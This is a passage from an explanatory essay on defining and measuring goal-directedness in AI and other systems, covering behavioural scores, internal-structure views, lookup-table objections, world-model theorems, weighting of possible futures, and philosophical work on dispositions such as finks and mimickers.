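This remedy needs a limit. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that is 1 for exactly that behaviour and 0 for everything else. The post conjectures that a simple goal could also fit any behaviour if combined with sufficiently elaborate false beliefs, gaps in knowledge or faults in reasoning. Stuart Armstrong's argument about faults in reasoning gives this some support. A system that is very good at pursuing a goal behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst action for the opposite goal, and the two descriptions are about equally short. A fair comparison must therefore count the complexity of the whole explanation, including any false beliefs, gaps in knowledge or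 faults in reasoning it assumes.

### Which variables, and which circumstances

MacDermott and colleagues say that their score depends heavily on the variables an investigator chooses. If the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, any system that never acts randomly gets the maximum score. They therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces. If the investigator leaves out the variable the system is actually pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. Describing an outcome in more or less detail can also change the score. For these reasons, they recommend treating the score as a measure of how much evidence a set of variables provides about a system's goals. They would treat a low score as a lack of evidence.

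The score also applies only to the circumstances of the measurement. Two policies that differ only in their first action may lead to different parts of the environment and so get very different scores. A goal that predicts behaviour well in some circumstances may also fail in others, perhaps because it was only correlated with the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the circumstances might expose such cases, but leave this to future work. Their method also requires running different policies in the environment, so a recording of past behaviour isn't enough.

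*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an internal model of the world guides an agent, and derives bounds from the agent's past behaviour on what it will do in environments where nobody has yet observed it. No method that uses behaviour alone can make tighter predictions without further assumptions.

### Is the measurement objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first examples involve goals the agent cannot reach. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, wandering at random pursues cheese as well as any other behaviour, so they conclude that a behavioural definition makes every agent goal-directed toward whatever it cannot influence. This doesn't seem right, since the measure gives every policy a score of zero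 in such a grid. They reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But a score of zero for every policy is correct if the score measures evidence, because nothing the mouse does in that grid could tell us whether it wants cheese.

Their point about granularity is more serious. One can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and the observed behaviour may fit equally well with or without it. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and cheese tomorrow may or may not satisfy it.

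Another example is two mice competing for the same cheese. What each mouse should do depends on what the other will do, and a simple causal model cannot contain such a loop. Some models from game theory can, but they require extra assumptions and quickly become too large to solve.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve these problems, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might reliably find cheese while only representing something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is weak evidence that goals leave no trace, since, as they acknowledge, the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job. Arghal and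 colleagues did recover rough information about a goal's location from a language model's internal activity.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework someone used to model it, and that people who look for intentional behaviour will of course find it.

The best reply is that the measurement is relative to a framework but not therefore subjective. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgment about agency needs a reference frame. The frame specifies the system's boundary, which variables count as causes of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. For example, one could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has that as its goal, unless a further principle rules this out. They describe the choice of frame as arbitrary. But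 a car's speed is also relative to a frame, and two people who agree on the frame will still get the same speed.

Two observers who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the circumstances will get the same score. They also won't find goals in every system. For example, a mouse that moves at random scores zero for every utility function over getting the cheese. This fits Dennett's position that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, even though one can detect it only by adopting a predictive strategy.

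We can also test many questions about how finely to describe a goal. To find out whether the mouse wants cheese or something yellow, we can put yellow soap in one arm of the corridor and white cheese in the other. If two descriptions of a goal predict the same behaviour in every future under consideration, a predictive account gives us no reason to choose between them. This won't satisfy someone who thinks there must still be a fact about which goal the mouse really has, and they will have to look for that fact inside the mouse.

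In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) start with a decision problem in which an agent sees only part of the situation. They then check whether a system's internal states can be consistently interpreted as beliefs about the hidden part, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs. This check gives a yes or no answer for a given system and problem without comparing predictions, though someone still has to choose the problem.

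Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether "objective" should mean free of any framework, a standard few measurements meet.

### Five tests for a definition

The literature on goal-directedness, especially in AI safety, suggests five tests for a definition:

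- **Restricted goals.** The definition must not allow every possible utility function to count as a goal, since every behaviour maximises one of them.
- **Explanation.** It should offer explanations in terms of goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the better these should predict its behaviour compared with mechanical explanations.
- **Generalisation.** More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their environment changes.
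- **Far-sightedness.** More goal-directed systems should take account of consequences further in the future. This comes mainly from AI safety, where many of the worrying scenarios involve long-term plans. Dennett has no such requirement.
- **Competence.** A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but a more goal-directed system should pursue it more efficiently.

These tests come from how people use the term, so they conflict where usage conflicts. Maximum entropy goal-directedness passes the test of explanation almost by definition. It passes the test of restricted goals only if the investigator keeps the system's own actions out of the utility function. It doesn't require far-sightedness. It also doesn't guarantee generalisation, because the score applies only to the circumstances in which it was measured.

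T does better on generalisation, as long as the range of futures is wide, but it does badly on competence. A chess player who always looks for the best move but loses every game has a T of zero toward winning, although assuming that the player is trying to win may be the best way to predict their moves.

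## Goals as internal structure, and the lookup table objection

On the structural view, whether a system has a goal depends on what is inside it. Suppose a chess program lists the legal moves, works out where each might lead, gives a high score to positions that checkmate the opponent, and plays the move with the highest score. Its code shows that it is trying to win, even if it loses every game. Reaching an outcome reliably is evidence that a system has a goal, and so is behaving as we would expect if it had the goal, but a system could do both without having it.

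### What might be inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Filan's bottle cap is not an optimiser by this definition, because its designer searched for a shape that would keep water in, but the cap itself does not search. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either. Training searches for network settings that produce few errors, but the resulting network usually just calculates a label.

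A system may appear to pursue one thing while searching for another. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the objective a perfect observer would infer from its behaviour. They imagine training an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that searches for ways to reach doors and one that searches for ways to reach red things could behave identically in those mazes, but they would go to different places in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

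By this definition, the right-mover is not an optimiser, and neither is the seeker, which only compares its position with the food's and takes a step. A version of the seeker that plans would predict how far from the food each available move would leave it, then pick the move with the smallest distance. This version is an optimiser, even though it takes the same steps as the ordinary seeker in all 256 futures.

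This difference seems slight, since a programmer tidying up the planning version might well replace it with the seeker's simple comparison. It is also hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. And the definition puts gradient descent, which only follows the local slope downhill, in the same class as a person planning a holiday. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

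A better argument for looking inside starts from bounded rationality. Real systems have limited knowledge and computing power, so they can pursue a goal without taking the best actions for it, like the wasp in the sugar-water trap. If a walker always stops two cells short of the food, it may be aiming for the food and misjudging the distance, or aiming to stop two cells away and judging the distance perfectly. Its behaviour on the line fits both explanations, but its code could show which distance it aims for.

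*Unsuccessful agents*, from the Dovetail research group, applies similar reasoning to systems that never succeed. It lists four kinds of environment that could defeat a real utility maximiser:

- The agent has no input or output at all.
- It can observe and do a great deal, but cannot observe the things that matter to its values.
- The world is too complicated for any model the agent can form.
- An adversary works out what the agent wants and brings about the opposite.

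In each case the agent runs the same program that would succeed elsewhere. The group treats these as edge cases because it expects agents to be good at optimising in general.

### A state that leads to one outcome by different routes

The structural view doesn't have to require search. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) argues that for a state that shapes a system's behaviour to count as representing something to be done, it must make a specific causal contribution to an outcome and be able to do so through different behaviours. For example, a state of the premotor cortex, a brain region involved in planning movement, can lead a monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions. The contribution is specific if fine-grained changes in the state produce fine-grained changes in the outcome. This excludes the brain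 states that keep someone balanced while throwing a ball, since they contribute to many actions and not specifically to throwing.

States that work in only one way are mere triggers. A nerve cell in the spinal cord can make a muscle contract only by firing and releasing its chemical signal. The arms of the Watt governor open the steam valve only through their linkage, so Ward denies that their angle represents the valve's opening. The governor still meets Nagel's condition for being goal-directed. Ward's requirement resembles plasticity, but it applies to a state inside the system. The state only has to be able to work in other ways, so one that always produces the same grasp still qualifies if it would have used other fingers after an injury.

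This account can distinguish the seeker from the right-mover. Suppose the seeker stores the food's position as a number in its memory. It uses the number to reach the food, stepping right from some cells and left from others, and changing the number changes where it stops. The number therefore represents an outcome. The right-mover has no such state, because it only steps right.

But the answer depends on how finely we distinguish behaviours. If taking twelve steps to the right is a different behaviour from taking five, the right-mover's rule might qualify as well. Ward discusses the same problem with the heart, which would count as representing something if beating 80 times a minute were a different behaviour from beating 90 times. One solution is to distinguish behaviours according to the purposes of the explanation, but then a state represents something only relative to those purposes.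 Another is to count behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. Ward accepts that this may raise the same problem in another form.

### What a table can imitate

Looking inside a system seems necessary because very different programs can behave in the same way. Suppose we list the seeker's move for each of the 256 pairings of its own cell with the food's cell, such as "in cell 3 with the food in cell 9, step right". A lookup table with these entries takes the same steps as the seeker, so it has the same T, optimisation power and predictive scores, which all depend only on behaviour. But the table does no planning and never compares the two positions.

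*Behavior versus structure*, another page from the Dovetail group, gives simpler examples. The expressions x + x and 2x always give the same result by different calculations, and so do different methods of sorting a list. Every computable function has infinitely many programs that compute it. Over any finite range of futures, a lookup table can match the behavior of a goal-pursuing system.

The objection is to using T, or any other behavioural score, as a definition of having a goal. T still measures the table's tendency correctly, because the table does tend to bring the walker to the food on a 16-cell line. The objection may also apply to Ward's account. If the table's program copies the food's position into memory before finding the right row, changing that number still changes where the walker stops, by steps in either direction.

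Two programs that agree in every test so far may differ in the next one, and their structure determines what they will do there. Someone might reply that if the programs always behave alike, it makes no practical difference which one we have. A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argued that calculating a function is, for most practical purposes, just a very good way of compressing its table. Alfred Harwood, who wrote the post, agrees that the difference matters little if the table covers every possible input. But a finite table usually can't cover them all.

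This is the best reason to care about structure, but it is easy to overstate. According to *Behavior versus structure*, agent-like structure implies that agent-like behaviour generalises. That is false if the behaviour includes success, because an agent would fail in some of the hopeless environments the group itself lists. We should expect an agent to keep trying to reach its goal in new environments, but not always to succeed, and it can try only if it has some way of acting.

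### The agent structure problem

Success over a fixed, finite range can't show that a system has a goal inside it, so we need to know what further conditions would. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* turns this into a mathematical research problem. Altair takes a class of policies and a class of environments, and imagines running every policy in every environment for t steps. Altair then discards every policy whose overall performance falls short of the ideal by more than a fixed amount, and asks how many of the remaining policies are agents, meaning they have a world model, a way of planning and a representation of values.

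Some of the remaining policies will be lookup tables. To remove them, Altair suggests also discarding policies whose descriptions exceed some length. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations. If each observation is one of two symbols, there are 1,024 sequences of ten observations and about a trillion of forty, so a complete table soon exceeds any reasonable limit. A shorter policy that does equally well must contain some compressed version of the behaviour, and the way it compresses the behaviour is its structure.

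Altair hopes for a theorem that would use the length limit, the running time and the performance to give a minimum "degree of agent structure" for any policy that meets those conditions. An ideal agent would have a degree of 1, and a lookup table perhaps 0. The minimum should approach 1 as the runs get longer, the performance gets closer to ideal and the length limit gets tighter. But the limit must be long enough to allow at least one real agent, because a program of a few lines can't do well in a wide range of environments.

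This isn't yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined the degree of agent structure. Some policies may also turn out to perform perfectly in the long run without being anything like agents. Altair would find that just as exciting as a proof, since either result would clarify what an agent is.

### Ruling out a table by its length

Harwood's post works out how long a lookup table has to be. Suppose a program has given correct answers to n different questions. A table that does the same must contain n inputs and n outputs, or 2n entries. It can shorten them by using a codeword for each string and a separate routine to translate. The codewords can't all be very short, however, because the program must be able to tell where one stops and the next begins. If the codeword for string i has ℓᵢ bits, any such code satisfies the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

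$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\le 1.$$

This works like a budget. A codeword of one bit uses up half of it, and a codeword of two bits uses up a quarter. If string i appears mᵢ times in the table, the table's total length is the sum of mᵢℓᵢ. The cheapest way to spend the budget gives shorter codewords to strings that appear more often. The best lengths are ℓᵢ = log₂(2n/mᵢ), so

$$L_{\min}=\sum_i m_i\log_2\frac{2n}{m_i}.$$

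If all the entries are different, each mᵢ is 1 and the minimum is 2n log₂(2n). For 100 questions with 100 different answers, that is 200 × log₂ 200, or about 1,529 bits. If a program is shorter than this and answers all 100 correctly, we can be sure without reading its code that it isn't a lookup table. Varied answers make the test stronger by raising the minimum, which would be only about 864 bits if all 100 answers were the same string.

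A table for the seeker on the 16-cell line needs at least 2,886 bits by this formula. The rule "step toward the food" fits in a line of code under 30 characters, or 240 bits, so a program that uses it easily passes. The right-mover's table needs at least 2,560 bits, and its rule is even shorter. Harwood's bound therefore shows that neither walker's program is a table, but this doesn't help us determine which of them has a goal.

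The bound has other limits. A program that passes might calculate a different function that happens to agree with the expected one on every question so far. It might also combine calculation with a small table. For example, to find the square of a number's last digit, a program could calculate the last digit and look up its square. Harwood doesn't count this as a lookup table, because calculating the last digit captures something about the function. As a commenter pointed out, almost all real programs are mixtures of this kind.

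Much also depends on what counts as a lookup table. Harwood's tables contain both the inputs and the outputs. If the questions are numbered, a program could store only the answers, in order, and use each question's number to find its answer. Storing 100 different answers this way would take about 664 bits, and most programmers would still call the stored list a lookup table.

For large systems, the test takes many questions. A neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each would have to answer about 275 million questions, all with different answers, before we could conclude that it is too small to store the answers in a table. There are enough possible questions because, as Harwood notes, a language model can receive far more different inputs than it could store.

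### Letting the environment outgrow the table

We can also rule out tables by making the environment larger, which doesn't require knowing the program's length. Suppose we extend the line to N cells, give a walker the seeker's 256-entry table, and have it stay put in any situation the table doesn't cover. It reaches the food in all 256 futures where both it and the food start in the original 16 cells. Otherwise it succeeds only if it starts on the food, which happens in N − 16 futures. The walker therefore succeeds in N + 240 of the N² possible futures, while the seeker succeeds in all of them.

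| Cells in the line | Futures | Table succeeds in | Seeker succeeds in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 340 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,240 | 1,000,000 |

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* proves a general theorem of this kind, but the line used here as an illustration isn't the post's environment. The post uses a growing series of environments, each containing the previous one, in which nothing can move from an older part into a newly added part. The line doesn't meet that condition, because a walker can step from cell 15 to cell 16.

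The first half of the proof compares a table with its default action. A finite table covers only finitely many combinations of goal and starting state. In all the others, the policy takes its default action at every step, just as it would without the table. So the table can add only a fixed number of successes to the default policy's total, however large the environment becomes. On the line, staying put succeeds in N futures, and the table adds 240. A policy therefore isn't a lookup table if its successes grow faster than those of every policy that always takes the same action.

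The second half shows what such a policy must contain, assuming that a finite automaton carries it out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one character at a time. The current state and the character it reads determine the next state, and the state at the end of the input determines the action.

The seeker needs only three states, called "stay", "left" and "right", if the input gives the walker's and the food's positions in binary, with the digits in pairs, starting from the largest place. The machine starts in "stay" and remains there as long as the two digits in each pair match. At the first mismatch, it moves to "right" if the food's digit is larger and to "left" if the walker's is, and it stays in that state for the rest of the input. These three states work for a line of any length because each has a loop that lets the machine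 read any number of further digits.

The theorem is that something like these loops is unavoidable. If only one action were the response to infinitely many inputs, we could make that action the default and list the exceptions in a finite table. So if a policy isn't a lookup table, at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. For each of these actions, some of the inputs have more symbols than the machine has states, so the machine must revisit a state while reading them, completing a cycle. The post concludes that the automaton contains at least two "classifying" cycles, one for each of two actions.

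The post acknowledges that this is a long way from agency. The two cycles can share the same states. For example, a machine that switches between "left" and "right" with every character it reads has a single cycle of states, and it ends on each action for infinitely many inputs. Its choice depends only on whether the input has an odd or even number of characters, which we wouldn't call pursuing a goal. The cycles show that the machine can respond to patterns shared by many inputs, but not that it has a world model, a way of planning or a representation of values.

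The theorem also implies nothing about a policy when one fixed action already does very well. For example, the right-mover always reaches the last cell, but this implies nothing about cycles. The result extends to pushdown automata, which have an additional kind of memory. Extending it to Turing machines, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, is left for future work.

### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

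More has been proved about world models than about any other part of Altair's proposed structure. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent's choices are enough to recover a model of its environment.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. Each goal is an ordered list of things to bring about, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth is the number of items in the longest list. The agent has a maximum failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

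Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, we can calculate an estimate P̂ with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.13 of the truth for an agent that can handle goals of depth 21, and within 0.05 for one that can handle depth 201.

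The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the line is slippery, and a step to the right from cell 3 succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent has to attempt this step ten times, returning to cell 3 after each attempt. Before the attempts, it must choose between action A, which commits it to at most k successes, and action B, which commits it to more than k. It can't affect how often the step works, so its best choice is the more probable result.

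The chance of more than seven successes is 68%, and the chance of more than eight is 38%. An ideal agent therefore chooses B when k is 7 or less and A when k is 8 or more. The switch at 8 out of 10 gives the estimate of 0.8. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because the wrong choice at 7 or 8 would reduce its chance of success by more than 10%. The estimate is less accurate when the failure rate is higher, because the agent can switch earlier or later, and more accurate when there are more attempts.

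Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent still did well on average. The method may therefore work for agents that do well on most goals even if they fail completely at a few.

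The goals must reach beyond the next state, though. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals about the next state without its choices revealing anything useful about the transition probabilities, because it only needs to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work. They make a related criticism of Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator must be a model of its system. They argue that it only shows that the regulator responds to each state in a fixed way. That response may be the same in every state, as it is for the right-mover.

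The world-model theorem doesn't answer the lookup table objection, because it applies to any system that makes the right choices, however it makes them. If we wrote the agent's first action for each k from 0 to 10 in a table with eleven rows, anybody could still find the 0.8 from the row where A replaces B. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Still, the theorem means that any system this capable must contain a lot of information about how its environment works.

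*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state. For random choices, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. In the example, an agent could toss a coin to choose between A and B before making the ten attempts, and it would succeed half the time whatever the value of P. That is always at least half the best possible chance, so a failure rate of one half would allow this agent, yet nobody could learn P from its choices. The paper also proves a version that needs far fewer goals, in which the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

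### Average success and the need for memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires agents only to do well on average over a set of tasks. The tasks are again bets, and the measure of failure is regret, the share of the best possible chance of success that the agent loses. If an event has a probability of 0.8, betting against it succeeds with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8, which is a regret of 0.75. In general, if the event's probability differs from one half by m and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, then

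$$\text{regret}=w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

Low average regret therefore means that the agent rarely bets wrongly on events whose probability is far from 0.5. It doesn't show that the agent's choices reflect exact probabilities, because an event with a probability of 0.6 and one with a probability of 0.9 call for the same bet. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi has the agent choose between a bet on the event and each of several lotteries with known odds. With ten suitably spaced lotteries, a perfect agent's choices give its probabilities with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

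Nayebi's argument about memory shows that the learner needs at least one bit of memory to succeed, whatever program it runs. In the earlier range, where half of all lines have reversed controls, a walker in cell 3 with food in cell 9 might have to bet on whether a step to the right will bring it closer. Its earlier steps have shown which kind of line it is on, but the seeker keeps no record of them. It has to bet the same way on both kinds of line, so its average regret is one half. The learner can avoid this only if something inside it differs between the two kinds of line.

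Nayebi also proves that if agents have almost no regret on the same tasks and remember no more than those tasks require, their memories match except for the labels on their states. The limit on memory matters because a lookup table with a separate row for every possible history remembers everything and would still pass all of Nayebi's tests.

These results also depend on the tasks. As Nayebi points out, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states that its goals never test. If every line has normal controls, the seeker needs no memory of its earlier steps. In all three papers the agent receives its goals from outside, so we couldn't tell from even a perfect reconstruction of its world model whether it has a goal of its own.

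## Which futures count, and what to say when the system fails

Nayebi's results depend on which tasks an agent faces, and T likewise depends on the range of futures and how they are weighted. People who use such a measure disagree about this choice first, because it can move a system's score from nearly zero to nearly one without any change in the system. For example, the right-mover's T toward the food rises from 1/16 to 0.9 if we stop weighting the futures equally and give 90% of the weight to those with the food in cell 15.

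The seeker's T toward the food is 1 either way, because a system that succeeds in every future in the range gets a perfect score under any weighting. The weighting matters only for systems that sometimes fail, as most real systems do.

### Equal weights, actual frequencies and simplicity

Equal weights depend on how we divide up the possibilities, so they are less neutral than they look. If we list the 16 cells where the food might be, each gets 1/16. If we list only two possibilities, that the food is next to the wall and that it is somewhere else, each gets 1/2, and the right-mover's T rises to 1/2. Equal weights also work only if the number of environments is finite.

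Weighting futures by how often they actually occur avoids both problems. It is the right choice for predicting how often a system will succeed next month in the same surroundings. But the score then describes the surroundings as much as the system. The right-mover's T would fall from 0.9 to zero if the food were always put in cell 9 instead of cell 15. Actual frequencies also give no weight to events that have never happened, and those may be the ones we most want to know about.

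Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give simpler environments more weight. They want to measure an agent's ability to do well in as many environments as possible, so they include every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi,$$

where E is the set of environments, V is the total reward the policy can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. If every environment paid 1 for ending in the target set and 0 otherwise, V would be the probability of success and the formula would be T, except that the weights need not add up to exactly one. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats the formula as one member of a large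 family, in which any non-negative weights define a measure.

Simple environments are favoured because an agent has to guess what kind of world it is in, and a sensible agent prefers the simplest guess that fits its evidence. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". He gives you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player would say yes, but in this game saying yes to that note gets you shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. That player does better in this one future, but the ordinary game, in which yes always wins the note, has a shorter description. If the exception takes ten more bits to describe, the game that includes it has only 1/1,024 of the ordinary game's weight.

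Description lengths depend on the computer that reads them, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose one machine places the food in cell 15, at the right-hand end of the line, when it reads a 0. For any other cell, it reads a 1 followed by four bits that give the cell. Cell 15 then has a weight of 1/2 and every other cell 1/32. After we rescale the weights to add up to one, the right-mover's T toward the food is 16/31. If a second machine uses the short code for the left-hand end instead, the right-mover's T is 1/31.

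| Weighting of the food's position | Right-mover | Seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each cell | 6% | 100% |
| Equal weight for "next to the wall" and "elsewhere" | 50% | 100% |
| Actual frequencies, with the food in cell 15 nine times in ten | 90% | 100% |
| Simplicity, with a short code for the right-hand end | 52% | 100% |
| Simplicity, with a short code for the left-hand end | 3% | 100% |

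Legg and Hutter argue that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But even a four-bit difference, as in this example, changes a weight by a factor of 16. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises this objection and also objects that the score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The 100-bit cutoff may be too low, because there are so many complex environments that their tiny weights could add up to a noticeable amount. Still, the weights have a finite total, so some finite set of environments must account for nearly all of the score.

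None of these weightings is correct for every purpose. When reasonable weightings give very different scores, describing the futures in which the system fails is more informative than choosing one score.

### A suitable proportion of cases

Philosophers who study dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass, have arrived at a similar formula. *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (Manley and Wasserman, 2008) describes several problems with accounts that rely on a single "if", such as the obvious account that a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped. One problem is that there are many ways to drop a glass, and the result may depend on which one we have in mind. In one of the paper's examples, a sturdy concrete block survives almost any fall but shatters if it lands on one particular corner at exactly the right angle. The block is not fragile even though that fall would break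 it, while a crystal glass that survives only one special kind of fall is fragile.

Their solution is that a thing is disposed to do something in certain circumstances if and only if it would do it in a "suitable proportion" of the specific cases that fit those circumstances. This also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, since the first would break in more cases.

Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, objects that "suitable" has hardly any content. A typical fragile thing might break in at least 70% of the cases where somebody drops it. But Manley and Wasserman also allow that Fred is disposed to become violent in the evening if he does so on about a third of evenings. And if the cases include every situation a glass might be in, a fragile glass may break in fewer than 1% of them, because in most it is safely in a cupboard. So almost any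 proportion can be suitable, and if the suitable one is just whichever makes the statement true, the account explains nothing.

T avoids part of this objection because it is a proportion over a stated range, and nobody has to decide whether that proportion is suitable. A glass can have a T toward breaking of 0.7 over falls and 0.005 over all situations, and both figures can be correct. The objection still applies when somebody wants a yes-or-no answer to whether a system tends toward an outcome. Comparing the system with the default may help. Fred's violence on a third of evenings is remarkable because most people are violent on far fewer, and the glass's 0.005 is high compared with a saucepan's figure.

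Vetter also raises a problem about chance. An object might have a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of fall. It is then not strictly true of any kind of fall that the object would break, because it might not. The proportion of cases in which it would break is zero, even though the object is obviously fragile. Vetter's solution is to make each case a complete history of the world, in which the object either breaks or does not. The futures in the definition of T are already complete in this way, so the definition gives the expected 99%.

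In the later paper *Dispositions without Conditionals*, Vetter (2014) identifies a disposition only by its result, without describing the circumstances. On this view, a fragile vase is one that can break easily.

### The cat at the mousehole

A low score makes it hard to say that the system was trying to succeed. In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler described a cat crouching in front of a mousehole that nothing comes out of. Most people would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse. Braithwaite's theory, as Scheffler understood it, attributes a goal to a system because observers have seen similar behaviour reach that goal in the past. Another critic, Lowell Nissen, called theories of this kind "trial and success" theories and complained that they leave out behaviour directed at goals that nothing ever reaches.

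The theory could drop the requirement of success, but it would need another way to identify the goal. The cat's crouching fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. As Tugby points out, a system-property theorist can't appeal to the cat's intentions any more than to a designer's.

Both problems are reasons to look at what would have happened instead of what did. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it, changed direction when it dodged, and caught it. T already includes possible runs with mice as well as the run that took place.

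This answers the problem of failure but only part of the problem of multiple goals. As Scheffler saw, the cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if somebody had put one down. One way to separate the two goals is to check which outcome the crouching makes more likely. Compared with a cat asleep on the sofa, a cat crouching at the hole is much more likely to catch a mouse that comes out, but only about as likely to get cream that somebody puts on the kitchen floor. The crouching therefore raises the cat's T toward having a mouse but not its T toward having cream. To tell whether the cat wants a mouse in particular or any small animal that lives in holes, we would also have to vary what came out.

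### Finks, antidotes and mimickers

Tugby points out that theories that define goals by what would happen face the same kinds of counterexample as theories of dispositions, and that critics of the goal theories often found these counterexamples first. There are three main kinds.

The philosopher C. B. Martin described the first kind in 1994. Suppose a wire counts as live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. If a live wire is connected to an "electro-fink", a machine that cuts the power at the instant of contact, no current would flow, yet the wire is live until something touches it. A fink, in this sense, removes a disposition just when something would have triggered it. Suppose the cat's owner would bring out salmon as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse and not catch it, although until then it was waiting to catch a mouse. Nissen had published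 a similar example in 1981, about somebody who wants to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock.

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) gives a more fanciful case. A sorcerer likes a fragile glass and, if anything strikes it, will instantly cast a spell to make it unbreakable. The glass has the same internal make-up as others from the same production line, so Lewis concludes that it is just as fragile, even though it would not break if struck.

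Lewis's repair relies on the fact that the spell and the electro-fink both work by changing the object that has the disposition. Suppose the glass now has some intrinsic property B, such as a certain molecular structure. We then imagine that the glass is struck and keeps B for as long as breaking would take. The glass is fragile if, for some such B, the blow and B would together cause it to break, and B is everything the glass itself contributes to the cause. The last condition excludes a glass that lacks part of what it needs to break and would acquire it only when struck.

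The repair can't require the whole glass to stay as it is, because a glass that never changed could not bend or crack, so it would never break. Likewise, the cat must keep only the state that makes it hunt, since a cat that stayed the same in every respect could not pounce. Tugby adapts the repair to say that if a mouse appeared and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough, it would catch the mouse. The salmon then makes no difference, because it works by changing those properties.

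The repair does not work for antidotes, which block the result without changing the thing itself. Alexander Bird's example is a pile of uranium large enough to start a runaway chain reaction. Boron rods in the pile absorb the radiation and prevent the reaction, but the uranium keeps its disposition. A parallel case is a bird of prey that never makes a kill because its victims cast strange shadows that confuse it.

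Lewis would include some antidotes in the description of the circumstances. A poison is then a substance that kills anyone who swallows it without its antidote. He suspected that it might make no substantive difference whether we do this or say that the antidote masks the poison's disposition. That is reasonable when there are one or two known antidotes, but a bird of prey can miss its victim for too many reasons to list.

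Mimickers, by contrast, produce the result when the disposition is absent. Lewis credits Daniel Nolan with the example of a Hater of Styrofoam, who recognises the sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck, and comes and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it isn't fragile in the ordinary sense. Lewis answers that "fragile" implies breaking by a certain direct process. Other words for dispositions don't imply this. For example, HIV counts as a lethal virus although it kills mainly by leaving its victims open to other infections.

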